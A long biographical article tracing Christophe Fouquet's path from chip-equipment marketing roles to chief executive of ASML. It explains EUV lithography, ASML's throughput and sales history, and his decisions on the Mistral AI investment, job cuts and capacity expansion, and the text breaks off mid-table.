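# Christophe Fouquet's career, from semiconductor equipment engineer to chief executive of ASML

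## Physics in Grenoble and first jobs at chip-equipment companies, 1994 to 2008

Christophe Fouquet, a French executive born in 1973, runs ASML, the Dutch company whose machines print circuits onto silicon. He became president and chief executive on 25 April 2024 (Middleton, 2024, *Introducing Christophe Fouquet, ASML's new CEO*). He also chairs the six-member Board of Management, which runs the company (ASML, *Board of Management*). *Europe's irreplaceable innovator* (Manzoni, 2025) put ASML's workforce at more than 44,000 and its 2024 net sales at €28.3 billion. Only ASML makes extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which chipmakers need to produce the most advanced chips.

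Fouquet joined ASML in 2008, after jobs at two American equipment makers. ASML had committed itself to EUV years earlier. The Irish Times therefore gave him too much credit in October 2026, when it wrote in *Cornering the market for machines that make Nvidia's AI chips* that he had built Europe's biggest business through a "total monopoly" over the most advanced chipmaking equipment.

### Printing a chip

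A chip begins as a small area of a wafer, a thin disc of silicon on which a fab (a chip factory) makes many chips at once. The fab builds the chip upwards in layers, with transistors at the bottom and wiring above them. Most layers go through roughly the same cycle:

1. The fab deposits a film of material on the wafer and coats it with a light-sensitive chemical called resist.
2. A lithography machine projects a shrunken image of that layer's pattern onto the resist. The pattern comes from a plate called a reticle.
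3. A developer washes away part of the resist, and the fab etches the film through the gaps.
4. Measuring tools check the result before the next layer goes on top.

Fouquet described the process in July 2026 on the podcast of Scottish Mortgage, a British investment trust that owns ASML shares. He said an advanced chip needs several dozen lithography steps, and sometimes several hundred.

The smallest printable feature is about k₁ × λ ÷ NA, where λ is the wavelength of the light and NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide an angle of light the optics gather. The factor k₁ covers everything else in the process, and for dense lines printed in one exposure it cannot fall below 0.25. A lithography company therefore has two main ways to print finer patterns, shortening the wavelength and increasing the numerical aperture.

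Deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, which are older and more widely used than EUV machines, work mostly at wavelengths of 248 or 193 nanometres (billionths of a metre). The most capable ones, immersion DUV machines, hold water between the lens and the wafer, which allows an aperture of 1.35. EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. EUV optics gather light from a narrower angle, with an aperture of 0.33, but the shorter wavelength far outweighs this, so wavelength divided by aperture (λ ÷ NA) drops from 143 nanometres for immersion DUV to 41 for EUV. ASML's newest generation, High-NA EUV, raises the aperture to 0.55, which lowers the figure to about 25.

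EUV light is hard to work with because air and glass both absorb it. The machine has to operate in a vacuum and steer the light with mirrors, each of which absorbs some of it. The light is also hard to make. In ASML's newest machines, a laser strikes pollen-sized droplets of tin 60,000 times a second, with three pulses for each droplet. On a Norwegian investment podcast, In Good Company's *HIGHLIGHTS* (2025), Fouquet said that producing enough of this light for an industrial tool had been a challenge for many years.

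Chipmakers use EUV only for the few layers that need it and print the rest with DUV. ASML ships far more DUV machines than EUV machines. Fouquet told Scottish Mortgage that DUV was the "workhorse" of lithography, and that customers still use most of the machines ASML shipped 40 years ago.

The companies that run the fabs, such as Intel, Samsung and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, buy these machines from equipment companies, some of which specialise in depositing and etching films, some in lithography and some in measurement. The equipment companies also supply installation, spare parts, software, upgrades, and engineers who can get a faulty machine working as promised again. According to Fouquet, ASML starts working with a customer before it designs the next tool, and both sides try to picture the industry five to 15 years ahead.

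### How ASML became the only EUV supplier

Two Dutch companies, the electronics group Philips and the equipment maker ASM International, founded ASML as a joint venture in 1984. It trailed its Japanese competitors for about 20 years, and Fouquet says it came close to bankruptcy many times. Two advances in deep-ultraviolet (DUV) lithography changed its position. The first was TWINSCAN, a machine introduced in the early 2000s with two moving stages, which could measure one wafer while it exposed another. The second was immersion lithography, which became widely used between 2005 and 2010.

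EUV was a longer gamble. Martin van den Brink, for decades ASML's leading technologist, had to choose the industry's future technology from EUV, e-beam lithography (which writes patterns with electrons) and nanoimprint (which stamps them). All three faced serious obstacles. Fouquet, who was not at ASML then and heard the story from him, says van den Brink chose EUV because it was the one that could scale if engineers solved its problems.

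Canon and Nikon gave up on EUV. MEXC's *The chip industry's strongest monopoly can't afford to get complacent* (2025), a repost of a summary of a Bloomberg profile, dates their exit to the early 2000s and attributes it to cost. That date is too early for Nikon, which was still building an experimental EUV machine later in the decade. ASML continued, and in 2012 its customers Intel, TSMC and Samsung bought shares in the company and helped fund the research. Lawrence Burns, the Scottish Mortgage manager who interviewed Fouquet, puts their investment at €4 billion. Burns says this was the clearest signal that EUV might work for a fund with little ability to judge the physics, because those three companies knew far more about the odds.

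Many people still doubted EUV. Fouquet remembers an article from around the time of an industry conference in 2014 that declared EUV dead. He dates its success to between 2018 and 2020 and says the technology roughly doubled ASML's size.

Nobody has caught up since. Burns, who has a financial interest as a shareholder, cites industry estimates that a competitor or state given an EUV machine would need 10 to 15 years to reverse engineer it. ASML would keep improving its own machines in the meantime, and Fouquet says the company now spends more on EUV research than it did a decade ago. An imitator would also have to copy the supply chain. ASML part-owns the company that makes its EUV optics, and Manzoni counts more than 5,000 suppliers in all.

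### Grenoble, Applied Materials and KLA-Tencor

Fouquet studied physics from 1994 to 1997, according to the Dutch business magazine Management Scope, and has a master's degree from the Institut Polytechnique de Grenoble, in south-eastern France. Some online profiles credit him with other schools, but ASML's biography does not support this. Improve the News Foundation, for example, lists École Polytechnique, Télécom Paris and the business school INSEAD.

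*ASML boss says young people are always asking him how to become a CEO* (Hogg, 2025) reports that Fouquet never aimed for an executive job in his early years and thinks students should choose a subject they enjoy rather than one picked for a career. He says the first part of a career is about proving yourself, and that this part of his own career ended when he took charge of a product unit at ASML. That part would include all of the years from 1994 to 2008.

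Fouquet was global product manager at Applied Materials from 1997 to 2001, according to the Milken Institute's *Christophe Fouquet*, which gives the fullest dated list of his posts. Applied Materials, based in California, is one of the largest chip-equipment companies. It is best known for machines that deposit, etch and polish the films on a wafer, the steps before and after lithography. The biographies do not name the product he managed.

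From 2003 to 2008 he was director of marketing at KLA-Tencor, another Californian company, now called KLA. Its main business is metrology and inspection, which means measuring printed patterns and finding defects in them. Fabs depend on this because a chip takes months to make and a fault in an early layer can ruin the work done on top of it. One routine measurement is overlay, which is how accurately a layer lines up with the one beneath. When overlay drifts, the lithography machine is an obvious possible cause, so people who sell measuring tools learn a lot about how lithography goes wrong. That was useful preparation for running ASML's Applications business later, though the biographies do not specify which KLA-Tencor tools he dealt with.

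A product manager at an equipment company turns chipmakers' needs into the specification of a machine. Suppose a fab is losing chips to particles too small for its current inspection tool to detect. The product manager finds out how small the particles are, how many wafers an hour the tool must check without holding up production, and what the fab would pay. These become targets for the design engineers. A tool set to catch smaller defects usually scans more slowly, so someone has to decide which customers' wishes to compromise on.

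Marketing in this trade is close to the same work at a higher level, and has little to do with advertising. The buyers are a few companies whose own engineers test a machine before committing to it. A marketing director decides which products the company should develop next, sets prices, and makes the technical case against a competitor's tool. Fouquet still talks about customers in these terms. "You need to understand what they do," he told Elstrom, Jacob and Mackenzie (2025) in *How ASML's Fouquet will keep pace with AI*, adding that you must also be able to explain how your own work solves their problem.

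### Was he an engineer?

Journalists often call Fouquet an engineer. Manzoni writes of a "French engineer", and van den Brink called him a "technologist" when ASML announced the succession, according to *Christophe Fouquet takes the reins at ASML* (van Gerven, 2023). Yet none of the posts listed for him before 2008 is an engineering post. His studies offer some support for the label, because the Grenoble institute is a group of engineering schools and three years is the normal length of a course at such a school in France. But his biographies describe the degree simply as a master's in physics.

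Fouquet's own account is better evidence. On the Scottish Mortgage podcast, Burns reminded him that he had once spoken of sleeping in one of TSMC's fabs in Taiwan. Fouquet confirmed it, saying "I used to be an apps engineer," and explained that a system at TSMC needed fixing and the team had to do whatever it took, including spending the night in the fab. An applications engineer ("apps" for short) works with the customer, often on site, to make a machine perform in that customer's process. The job is hands-on and technical, but different from designing the machine.

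He said only that the episode happened "a long time ago" and did not name the employer. It probably wasn't ASML, because the earliest post there that Management Scope lists for him is senior director of marketing. The public record does not otherwise show where he did the job. Global product manager would be a senior title for someone fresh from university, so the one-line entry covering four years may omit an earlier junior post. He could also have done the job at KLA-Tencor, or in the years for which his biographies list nothing.

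The Milken Institute, Management Scope and SEMICON India's *Christophe Fouquet*, whose text follows ASML's own biography, all list Fouquet's job at Applied Materials as ending in 2001 and his job at KLA-Tencor as starting in 2003. None of the three gives months or explains the gap, which includes all of 2002 and could have lasted anywhere from just over a year to nearly three.

The available evidence supports calling Fouquet an engineer by training and in one early job of uncertain date. His documented career before ASML was in deciding what machines should do and persuading chipmakers to buy them. Peter Wennink, his predecessor as chief executive, told van Gerven that many ASML executives start out in technical roles and grow into business ones.

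### The machine in Albany

Fouquet says he applied to ASML because of a machine he saw by chance while visiting a chip facility in Albany, New York. The machines he could see from a corridor looked much alike, he told Scottish Mortgage, except for one that was enormous, covered in pipes, and reminded him of a spaceship or a fusion reactor. His hosts told him it was ASML's EUV Alpha tool, an early research version of the machines that chipmakers now use in production. He knew little about the company and wondered what kind of firm "has the guts to do something like this". He sent his résumé the next day.

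Fouquet gave no date for the visit, but ASML delivered that tool to Albany in 2006 and he interviewed for a job in 2007, so the visit must have happened between the two. He told the story to a shareholder almost 20 years later, when he was chief executive, and it flatters the company. Still, the dates fit, and it is believable that he barely knew ASML, which MEXC describes as obscure and worth less than $10 billion when he joined.

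Van den Brink hired Fouquet after a breakfast interview in San Jose, California. Elstrom and colleagues report that Fouquet asked for a position one level below the one on offer so that he would have time to learn the technical details of the machines. If this was the marketing directorship that Management Scope lists, it was still a senior position. He started in 2008 on the DUV side of the company and spent weeks with the product catalogue until he could recite the machines' main features by heart.

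## Running ASML's Applications and EUV businesses, 2008 to 2022

Fouquet spent his first years at ASML in marketing and product management for DUV. He began as senior director of marketing and became vice president of product management in 2011, according to Management Scope's *Huidige functies Christophe Fouquet*. The two jobs cover consecutive steps in how ASML plans its machines. According to ASML's *Integrated Report 2018*, marketing first works out what customers will need and when. The product organisation then decides which machines could feasibly meet those needs, and a separate plan sets out the technology to develop for them. These plans usually look five years ahead.

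In those years, DUV immersion machines could not print lines finer than about 38 nanometres in one exposure, and EUV was late. Chipmakers got round the limit by splitting the pattern of a single layer across several exposures, a technique called multiple patterning. Each exposure had to line up very precisely with the others, so ASML kept improving the accuracy of its immersion machines. Fouquet's biographies do not link him to a particular DUV machine, but the business he ran next also focused on accuracy.

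### The Applications business

In 2013 Fouquet became executive vice president of Applications, the business line that sells software and measuring tools to help customers print patterns accurately. ASML uses the term "holistic lithography" for the combination of these products with its scanners, as modern lithography machines are called.

The software corrects a pattern before the fab prints it. Light spreads as it passes the fine details on a reticle, so corners print rounded and lines print short. The software simulates the exposure and alters the reticle design to compensate. If a line would print 10 nanometres short, it lengthens the line, simulates the exposure again, and repeats this until the predicted result matches the intended design. ASML acquired this technology in 2007, before Fouquet arrived, by buying the American company Brion.

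The measuring tools check the wafer afterwards. ASML's optical tool, YieldStar, measures overlay, which is how well the layers line up. In 2016 ASML began rolling out a version that sends its measurements to software that helps the fab control production.

A simplified example shows how the feedback works. Suppose a fab can tolerate an overlay error of 2.5 nanometres, the figure for matching EUV and DUV machines in Silicon Semiconductor's *ASML Announces Holistic Lithography Product Suite for The 7/5 Nanometer Node*. The tool measures three marks in a line across a wafer:

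| Position of mark | Measured error | Error after correction |
|---|---|---|
| 100 mm left of centre | 0.8 nm to the left | 0.1 nm |
| Centre | 0.9 nm to the right | 0.2 nm |
| 100 mm right of centre | 3.2 nm to the right | 0.1 nm |

The right-hand mark is out of tolerance. The software calculates that nearly all of the error comes from two faults. The whole layer sits 1.1 nanometres too far right, and it is stretched by 2 nanometres for every 100 millimetres from the centre. The error at a distance of x millimetres to the right of centre is therefore about 1.1 + 0.02x nanometres. The software sets the scanner to apply the opposite shift and stretch to the next wafers. If those wafers behave like the first one, only the small errors in the last column remain. The fab can also rework the first wafer by stripping off the resist and printing the layer again, because it has not etched anything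 yet.

Real systems measure many more marks and fit more complicated distortions, but they cannot remove errors that vary randomly from wafer to wafer.

The main acquisition of Fouquet's years at Applications was Hermes Microvision (HMI), a Taiwanese maker of electron-beam inspection tools. ASML announced the deal in June 2016, issued €1.5 billion of bonds the next month to help pay for it, and completed it in November. An electron beam can show much finer detail than light, but inspecting a whole wafer with one is impractically slow. According to ASML's slides (2016), Brion's software would predict which features were most likely to print badly, and the electron-beam tool would inspect those first. Its measurements would then improve both the software's predictions and the scanner's settings. By the end of 2018 ASML had shipped several tools that worked this way and had produced a first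 image with an experimental multi-beam version.

Sales in all the main product categories grew in 2017, Fouquet's last full year in charge of Applications, according to Silicon Semiconductor's *ASML Exceeds €9 Billion Sales in 2017*. Applications was still small compared with the scanner business. In 2020, two years after he left Applications, ASML sold 137 metrology and inspection machines for €350 million, about 3 per cent of its system sales. By 2022 these sales had risen to €660 million, according to ASML's *Annual Report 2022*. Both amounts exclude software licences.

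Fouquet presented the holistic lithography business to investors in New York in October 2016, as the programme of ASML's *Investor Day 2016* (2016) shows. Others also helped devise the strategy. Martin van den Brink, then chief technology officer, had given a talk earlier that year, *Holistic lithography and metrology's importance in driving patterning fidelity*, which covered feedback from measurements made outside the scanner. Jim Koonmen was general manager of Brion until 2015 and later ran the whole Applications line for five years.

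This was probably the job Fouquet had in mind when he said that the "proving yourself" part of his career ended once he took charge of a product unit. Hogg dates that change to more than a decade before 2025, which fits. From then on, Fouquet said, he asked himself where he could do something that mattered. When young people ask him how to become a chief executive, which he calls "almost an absurd question", he similarly tells them to look for work that excites them tomorrow, and warns that they probably won't become chief executive anyway. He had followed the same approach in 2008, when he took a lower position than ASML offered him so that he could learn about the machines.

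### Taking over EUV

Fouquet moved to EUV in 2018 and joined the Board of Management at that year's shareholder meeting. ASML's report for 2018, published in February 2019, lists him as executive vice president EUV. The Milken Institute gives the same title for 2018 to 2022, and Middleton dates his appointment as chief business officer to 2022. SEMI's speaker biography, *Christophe Fouquet, ASML*, and Management Scope both wrongly give his title from 2018 as chief business officer. The biography probably pairs his last title before chief executive with the date he joined the board.

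By then, the debate about whether to pursue EUV had long been over. Van den Brink (2006) argued for it in *The only cost effective extendable lithography option*, presented at a conference in Barcelona two years before Fouquet joined ASML.

The harder question was whether EUV could ever process wafers fast enough to be worth buying. Scottish Mortgage's notes from 2013 put the first-generation machine well below its target. The article that declared "EUV is dead" appeared the next year, at the time of a conference held by SPIE, the optics society. Fouquet told Scottish Mortgage that the article showed how much difficulty ASML was having. He says the company carried on because its engineers believed the industry needed the machine, and that it wasn't thinking about the commercial reward. That account is flattering, given that ASML and three of its largest customers had invested heavily in the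 project. Fouquet was also describing other people's work, since he was running Applications in 2014.

When EUV was still in development, Van den Brink argued in *Lithography continues to drive Moore's law* that the machines were good enough for chipmakers to start qualifying their production processes while ASML kept improving them.

### Throughput and availability

Fouquet's task was to turn a working machine into one that fabs could rely on for volume production. The two most important measures for this are throughput, the number of wafers the machine processes in an hour, and availability, the share of time it is in working order. A machine with a throughput of 125 wafers an hour and an availability of 80 per cent can process at most 125 × 24 × 0.8 = 2,400 wafers a day.

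A fab that starts 1,000 wafers a day, each with ten EUV layers, would need 10,000 exposures a day. That would take ten machines at 1,000 exposures a day each, or five at 2,000. ASML (2016) valued a backlog of ten EUV systems at about €1 billion, so needing five fewer machines would have saved the fab roughly €500 million.

Half-finished wafers also pile up whenever an EUV machine stops, because a fab cannot simply send an EUV layer to a DUV machine. The DUV machine would need different reticles and several exposures to print the same pattern. The light source caused many of the stops. Tin from the droplets gradually dirties the mirror that collects the light, and engineers have to shut the machine down to replace the mirror.

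In early 2016 ASML reported EUV throughput of more than 1,350 wafers a day, and three machines at customers' sites averaged more than 80 per cent availability over four weeks. Its best immersion DUV machine was processing more than 4,000 wafers a day at the time. Two years later, one customer ran an EUV machine at over 1,000 wafers a day for more than six weeks, and another reached a peak of more than 2,000. ASML presented these results as successes, though the machine in the six-week run may have been delivering little more than a third of its rated throughput. Both customers were using the NXE:3400B, which was rated at 125 wafers an hour, or 3,000 a day if it never stopped.

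EUV sales grew quickly all the same:

| Year | EUV systems sold | EUV system sales | Newest model | Wafers per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 11 | about €1.1 billion | NXE:3400B | 125 |
| 2018 | 18 | about €1.9 billion | NXE:3400B, improved | 145 |
| 2019 | 26 | about €2.8 billion | NXE:3400C | 170 |
| 2020 | 31 | €4.5 billion | NXE:3400C | 170 |
| 2021 | 42 | €6.3 billion | NXE:3600D | 160 (at a higher dose) |
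| 2022 | 40 | €7.0 billion | NXE:3600D | 160 (at a higher dose) |

The apparent drop in throughput in 2021 comes from a change in how ASML rated its machines. Throughput depends on the dose, the light energy the resist needs per unit of area. ASML rated the earlier models at 20 millijoules per square centimetre and the NXE:3600D at 30, but at the same dose the NXE:3600D is faster.

The table counts a system when ASML records the sale, which can be later than the date it leaves the factory. This explains the dip in 2022. ASML shipped 54 EUV systems that year, according to the *ASML Holding N.V. Q4 FY2022 Earnings Call*. To get machines to customers sooner, it was skipping some of the tests it normally runs in its factory, so it could record the sale only after the customer had installed and accepted the machine.

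ASML also specified higher availability, more than 90 per cent, for the NXE:3400C, which it planned to deliver from the second half of 2019. It expected the first commercial chips with EUV layers to reach the market that year. Average revenue per EUV system rose from €144 million in 2020 to €176 million in 2022, and ASML attributed the growth in EUV sales in 2022 mainly to the appeal of the NXE:3600D.

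Supply became the main difficulty. Peter Wennink, the chief executive, wrote in the 2022 report that ASML had more unhappy customers that year than he would have liked, and blamed the after-effects of the pandemic, the war in Ukraine and shortages of materials. Lawrence Burns of Scottish Mortgage recalls that Fouquet made a great effort to visit TSMC in Taiwan during the pandemic.

### Preparing High-NA EUV

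Fouquet's other task in EUV was the next generation, High-NA EUV. Its larger numerical aperture shrinks the finest printable detail from about 13 nanometres to 8, so chipmakers can print some patterns in one exposure instead of two or more.

The wider aperture would make light strike the reticle at such steep angles that the incoming and reflected beams would overlap and the reticle would reflect the light poorly. The optics avoid this by shrinking the pattern by a factor of eight in one direction instead of the usual four. Each exposure then covers half the usual area, so the machine needs twice as many exposures to fill a wafer. To keep throughput up, the stage that carries the reticle has to move much faster. Fouquet says it accelerates at up to 32g, several times as fast as a fighter jet can, while positioning the reticle to within nanometres. In 2018 ASML was planning for 185 wafers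 an hour, according to slides on the website of EUV Litho, a conference organiser.

ASML had committed to High-NA before Fouquet took over EUV. In 2016 it agreed to help fund research and new facilities at Zeiss, its German optics supplier, and in 2017 it paid €1 billion for an indirect 24.9 per cent stake in the Zeiss subsidiary that makes the optics. In April 2018, the month Fouquet joined the board, three customers placed the first orders, for a total of four research machines, and took options on eight machines for volume production.

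ASML aimed to start shipping the research machines in 2021 but did not ship the first until December 2023. By the end of 2022 it had orders for a production model, the EXE:5200, and planned to be able to build 20 High-NA systems a year by 2027 or 2028. In 2025 it delivered the first EXE:5200B that met its full specification, according to ASML's *In conversation with our CEO, Christophe Fouquet*. Fouquet said in a July 2026 ASML video, cited in Buteau's *Lessons from Christophe Fouquet*, that Intel was using High-NA for some of the chips it had in production.

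### Credit for EUV

SEMI's biography credits Fouquet with "spearheading the industrialization" of EUV. That fairly describes his job, but several other people and companies also have a strong claim to credit for the result.

As chief technology officer, Van den Brink was responsible for research and development at board level throughout Fouquet's years in EUV, and the head of development and engineering reported to him. Frédéric Schneider-Maunoury ran operations. Fouquet ran the business line. His job was to agree with customers on what the machines had to do and by when, and to get the rest of ASML and its suppliers to deliver it.

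The suppliers solved many of the hardest physical problems. Zeiss was ASML's only supplier of optics, and in 2018 it received 28 per cent of what ASML spent on producing its systems. The light sources came from Cymer, an American company that ASML bought in 2013 to speed up EUV development. Koonmen became Cymer's chief executive after leaving Brion. Intel, TSMC and Samsung helped pay for the research until the end of 2017 under the 2012 co-investment deal.

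The timing also limits how much credit Fouquet can take for the technical progress. EUV had already reached 125 wafers an hour in 2017. ASML announced the NXE:3400C only nine months after he took over, so its design must have been largely settled when he arrived. He has a better claim to the later introduction of that model and the NXE:3600D in customers' fabs, and to the increase in annual EUV sales from 18 systems to 42 in three years. But no public account separates his decisions from the work of the thousands of people involved.

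In 2022, ASML made Fouquet chief business officer. His responsibilities grew from EUV to all of the company's product businesses (ASML, 2023).

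## Appointment as chief executive and his main decisions, 2022 to 2026

As chief business officer, Fouquet had to weigh EUV against DUV and Applications, which share some engineers and suppliers, and often customers. Zeiss, for example, makes optics for both EUV and DUV machines. If Zeiss could expand production of only one type in a given year, someone at ASML had to decide which customers would wait.

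Other executives still ran much of the company. Van den Brink led research and development, Schneider-Maunoury led operations, and Roger Dassen was chief financial officer. ASML's net sales rose 30 per cent in 2023, Fouquet's only full year in the post. But it began the year with about €40 billion of unfilled orders, so the rise came more from filling earlier orders than from winning new ones.

### The succession

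On 30 November 2023 the Supervisory Board announced that it intended to make Fouquet chief executive. The board appoints ASML's executives and must notify shareholders, who do not vote on the choice. Its chairman, Nils Andersen, said Fouquet understood ASML's technology and the wider chip industry, partly from working at other companies, and fitted ASML's culture. Wennink told van Gerven that Fouquet knew all the customers and was "a known entity". In ASML's announcement, Van den Brink said that he and Fouquet had worked together closely for years and that he was happy Fouquet would lead the technology organisation.

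Outgoing executives rarely criticise their successor in a press release, so the praise is weak evidence. But the reasons given show that ASML wanted continuity, and nobody mentioned a problem for the new chief executive to fix.

Wennink and van den Brink retired on 24 April 2024, when their terms ended. Fouquet started the next day on a four-year term that runs to 2028.

### From two presidents to one

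ASML had two presidents from 2013 until Fouquet took over from both of them. Wennink, who had joined as chief financial officer in 1999, was chief executive and led the business side. Van den Brink was chief technology officer.

To reduce Fouquet's workload, ASML created the post of chief customer officer for Jim Koonmen, who had been running Applications. The other members of the new board were responsible for finance, operations and purchasing, according to Middleton. None of them was chief business officer or chief technology officer.

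The main doubt was whether ASML could manage without van den Brink. He had worked there since its founding in 1984 and had been its top technologist since 1999, and van Gerven reported that many people considered him irreplaceable. Wennink replied that technology development at ASML "isn't a one-man band" and pointed to strong people in research and engineering. Fouquet said van den Brink was leaving the company one more challenge, "which is to keep going without him". Fouquet promised to apply two of van den Brink's lessons, putting the customer at the centre of strategy and accepting that innovation sometimes takes a rough debate.

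Wennink's reply only partly answers the doubt. A strong engineering department can develop a technology once somebody has chosen it, but Van den Brink's reputation rests largely on choosing which technologies to develop. Sterling (2025), in *ASML appoints veteran Pieters as chief technology officer*, credits Van den Brink with the difficult choices that took ASML past Nikon and Canon.

ASML had no chief technology officer for almost 18 months before it appointed Marco Pieters on 9 October 2025. Pieters had joined the company as a software engineer in 1999, after a master's degree in mathematics at Delft. He later led the business line for standard EUV machines and then Applications, according to ASML's profile of him (2026). He joined the Board of Management on 22 April 2026, bringing it back to six members.

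Pieters has van den Brink's old title but ranks lower, as an executive vice president reporting to Fouquet rather than a president alongside the chief executive, as van den Brink was with Wennink, according to ASML (2025). The company presented the appointment as part of its succession planning and did not explain why the post had been empty. It may have planned all along to fill the post later, or found the combined job was too much for one person.

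The designs of the products ASML has launched since 2024 go back years, so it is not possible to tell from them whether the company is worse off without van den Brink. One of them, the XT:260, does fit a priority that Fouquet has stressed. First shipped in 2025, it is ASML's first machine for advanced packaging, in which manufacturers join several chips into one unit, often by stacking them. Packaging features are much larger than those on the chips, so the machine can use i-line light, which has a wavelength of 365 nanometres. ASML says the machine is up to four times as productive as existing tools. Fouquet called it an early result of always asking where ASML can add the most value, though its development may well have started before he took over.

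### The October 2024 orders

Fouquet had been chief executive for less than six months when ASML accidentally published its third-quarter results a day early, on 15 October 2024. ASML (2024) reported new orders of €2.6 billion, including €1.4 billion for EUV. Analysts had expected total orders to be about twice as high. ASML also narrowed its forecast for 2025 sales from €30–40 billion to €30–35 billion. Its shares fell about 16 per cent that day, their largest one-day fall since 1998.

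The error only brought the bad news forward by a day. Sales for the quarter were healthy at €7.5 billion, but orders, which indicate sales a year or more ahead, were weak. Fouquet said that demand from AI was strong but other parts of the chip market were taking longer to recover.

Quarterly orders are also an erratic measure. A few customers place most of them, and a single EUV machine can cost more than €200 million, so delaying one order by a few weeks can change the total a lot. In the next quarter, orders rebounded to €7.1 billion. ASML stopped publishing the quarterly figure in 2026. That should prevent some false alarms, but investors now have to rely more on the company's descriptions. In July 2026, Fouquet called order intake "extremely strong" without giving a number.

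ASML's sales in 2025 were €32.7 billion, close to the middle of the reduced forecast range that had alarmed investors.

In July 2025 Fouquet gave another warning, withdrawing his forecast that sales would grow in 2026 because of trade disputes and global tensions, and the shares fell 11 per cent, according to The Edge Singapore. The warning proved too cautious, as orders three months later had reached €5.4 billion, twice the figure of a year earlier. ASML (2025) still said only that it did not expect sales in 2026 to be lower than in 2025.

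### The investment in Mistral

In September 2025 ASML invested €1.3 billion in Mistral AI, a French company that develops large language models. ASML became Mistral's largest shareholder, with about 11 per cent, and Dassen took a seat on its strategic committee. The investment equalled about seven weeks of ASML's profit that year.

ASML's stated reason was technical. In a statement quoted by TipRanks, it said the partnership would let it build AI into its entire "holistic" range of scanners, software and measuring tools. Fouquet said in ASML's annual interview that customers would get better systems sooner and that ASML would become more efficient. There is plenty of such work to do, because the machines run on a great deal of software and fabs produce far more measurements than engineers can read.

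This explains why ASML would want to use AI better than it explains why ASML would buy part of an AI company. ASML could have paid for Mistral's models as a customer, or chosen a supplier with stronger ones. Owning shares gives it some influence over what Mistral develops, and may make it easier to share confidential data. Many commentators also saw a political motive, since the investment helped a European company compete with much larger American ones.

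In the same interview, which looked back on 2025, Fouquet still described the benefits as yet to come, saying the partnership "lays foundations" for better products and processes. ASML has not published a figure for its gains so far, so it is too early to judge the investment.

### Job cuts and the staff survey

On 28 January 2026 ASML reported a record annual profit of €9.6 billion and announced a plan to cut about 1,700 jobs, or 3.8 per cent of its workforce. Most were management posts in the technology and IT organisations, in the Netherlands and the United States. ASML said it wanted to remove bureaucracy so that engineers could concentrate on innovation.

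Fouquet said the latest employee survey had shown a clear demand for simpler processes, though that is different from a demand for redundancies. Only two months before the announcement, he had described the company more positively, telling Manzoni that ASML "still feels like a family" and had no hierarchy.

The Dutch unions objected strongly. One of them, CNV, said the plan had taken it completely by surprise (Arshad, 2026, *ASML's CEO is putting his paycheck on the line for employee morale*). ASML reached an outline agreement with four unions in May and completed it in June. The agreement kept the plan to remove management posts but rules out compulsory redundancies until 1 May 2027. It relies heavily on moving people to other jobs within the company, which ASML said could save several hundred posts.

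In ASML's annual staff survey, the engagement index fell from 78 per cent in 2025 to 73.5 per cent in 2026. More than 38,000 of roughly 44,000 employees took part, so a small unhappy group cannot explain the fall. In an October memo to staff, Fouquet called it a "disruptive and emotional year" and linked the lower score to the restructuring.

He also announced that a new Workplace Experience Index would affect senior leaders' long-term pay, including his own. The index combines answers to six survey questions, including whether employees trust senior leaders' decisions, feel safe speaking up, and believe their direct manager cares about them.

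The memo gave no figure for how much pay would depend on the index, and no start date. Few executives will change how they work for 2 per cent of a bonus, for example, while 20 per cent will get their attention but also give them a reason to press staff for good scores. Fouquet cannot set his own terms, because a committee of the Supervisory Board sets the pay of the Board of Management.

### Building more machines

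By the middle of 2026 ASML's main problem was that it could not build machines fast enough. ASML (2026) set out a plan in July to raise capacity by 30 per cent in 2027, and said it was looking into another 30 per cent in 2028. The plan covers standard EUV machines, which ASML calls "low NA" to distinguish them from High-NA, and immersion DUV machines:

| Machines a year | 2026 | 2027 (planned) | 2028 (under study in July) |
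|---|---|---|---|
| Standard EUV | about 65 | about 85 | about 110 |
| Immersion DUV | about 130 | about 170 | about 220 |

According to Hsiao (2026), in *ASML signals pricing power and a two-year capacity sprint*, ASML intended to do this without building new cleanrooms, the dust-free halls where it assembles machines. It would therefore have to assemble more machines in its existing space, and its suppliers would have to deliver more parts.

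In October Fouquet said he now expected ASML's planned supply to fall short of demand in both 2027 and 2028. Customers kept raising their forecasts, and some wanted to discuss orders for 2029 and 2030. "So we have to do more," he said, as quoted in Xinhua's *ASML explores capacity expansion beyond 30 pct increase for 2028* (2026). ASML was looking for extra capacity mainly in 2028 and beyond.

In November 2022, when Fouquet was chief business officer, ASML aimed to be able to build 90 standard EUV machines a year by 2025 or 2026. It reached about 65, and even the plan for 2027 falls slightly short of the old target. The current model, the NXE:3800E, can process 220 wafers an hour, up from 160 for the model ASML was selling in 2022, so 65 of the new machines can print about as much as 90 of the old ones. But ASML already knew when it set the target that faster models were coming. With hindsight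 it should have expanded sooner, though the weak orders of 2024 would have made that hard to defend at the time.

Upgrades add output more quickly because they let customers print more wafers on machines they already own. Sales of services and upgrades rose from €2.5 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to €3.3 billion in the third. *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports that upgrade sales beat expectations and helped lift the profit margin.

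The shortage also gives ASML more power over prices. Hsiao reports that ASML planned to raise prices across its equipment despite resistance from TSMC, its largest customer. In November 2025, Fouquet told Manzoni that a company in ASML's position might be tempted to "abuse everyone" and raise prices, but that this works only in an industry that stands still. Charging more for a faster machine would be consistent with that view, but a general increase during a shortage is harder to reconcile with it.

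ASML began building a second large campus in Eindhoven on 8 September 2026. It could eventually hold up to 20,000 workplaces, according to Hsiao (2026), in *ASML chooses Netherlands for major expansion after warning it could build abroad*. Fouquet inherited the project from his predecessors, who retired two days after ASML and the city signed a letter of intent for it.

Expansion is risky because ASML has to hire people and commit suppliers long before it delivers a machine, and Nordqvist (2026), in *ASML weighs more capacity after a record €11.7 billion quarter*, points out that a customer's interest in a future order is not a sale. News in November 2026 was mixed. The headlines collected in 鉅亨網's *#ASML 新聞*, a Taiwanese financial news page, include a forecast by the research firm Bernstein that chipmakers' spending on equipment will grow by 39 per cent in 2027 and 28 per cent in 2028. They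 also include a sharp fall in chip shares, including ASML's, and an estimate by JPMorgan that a proposed American export law could cut ASML's 2028 sales by about 10 per cent. Fouquet remained confident, saying on a podcast on 25 November that the growth of AI data centres depended on how fast ASML could expand.

### How much of the growth is his?

ASML's sales barely grew in the year Fouquet took over, then rose quickly:

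| Year | Net sales | Change | Net profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | €27.6 billion | +30% | €7.8 billion |
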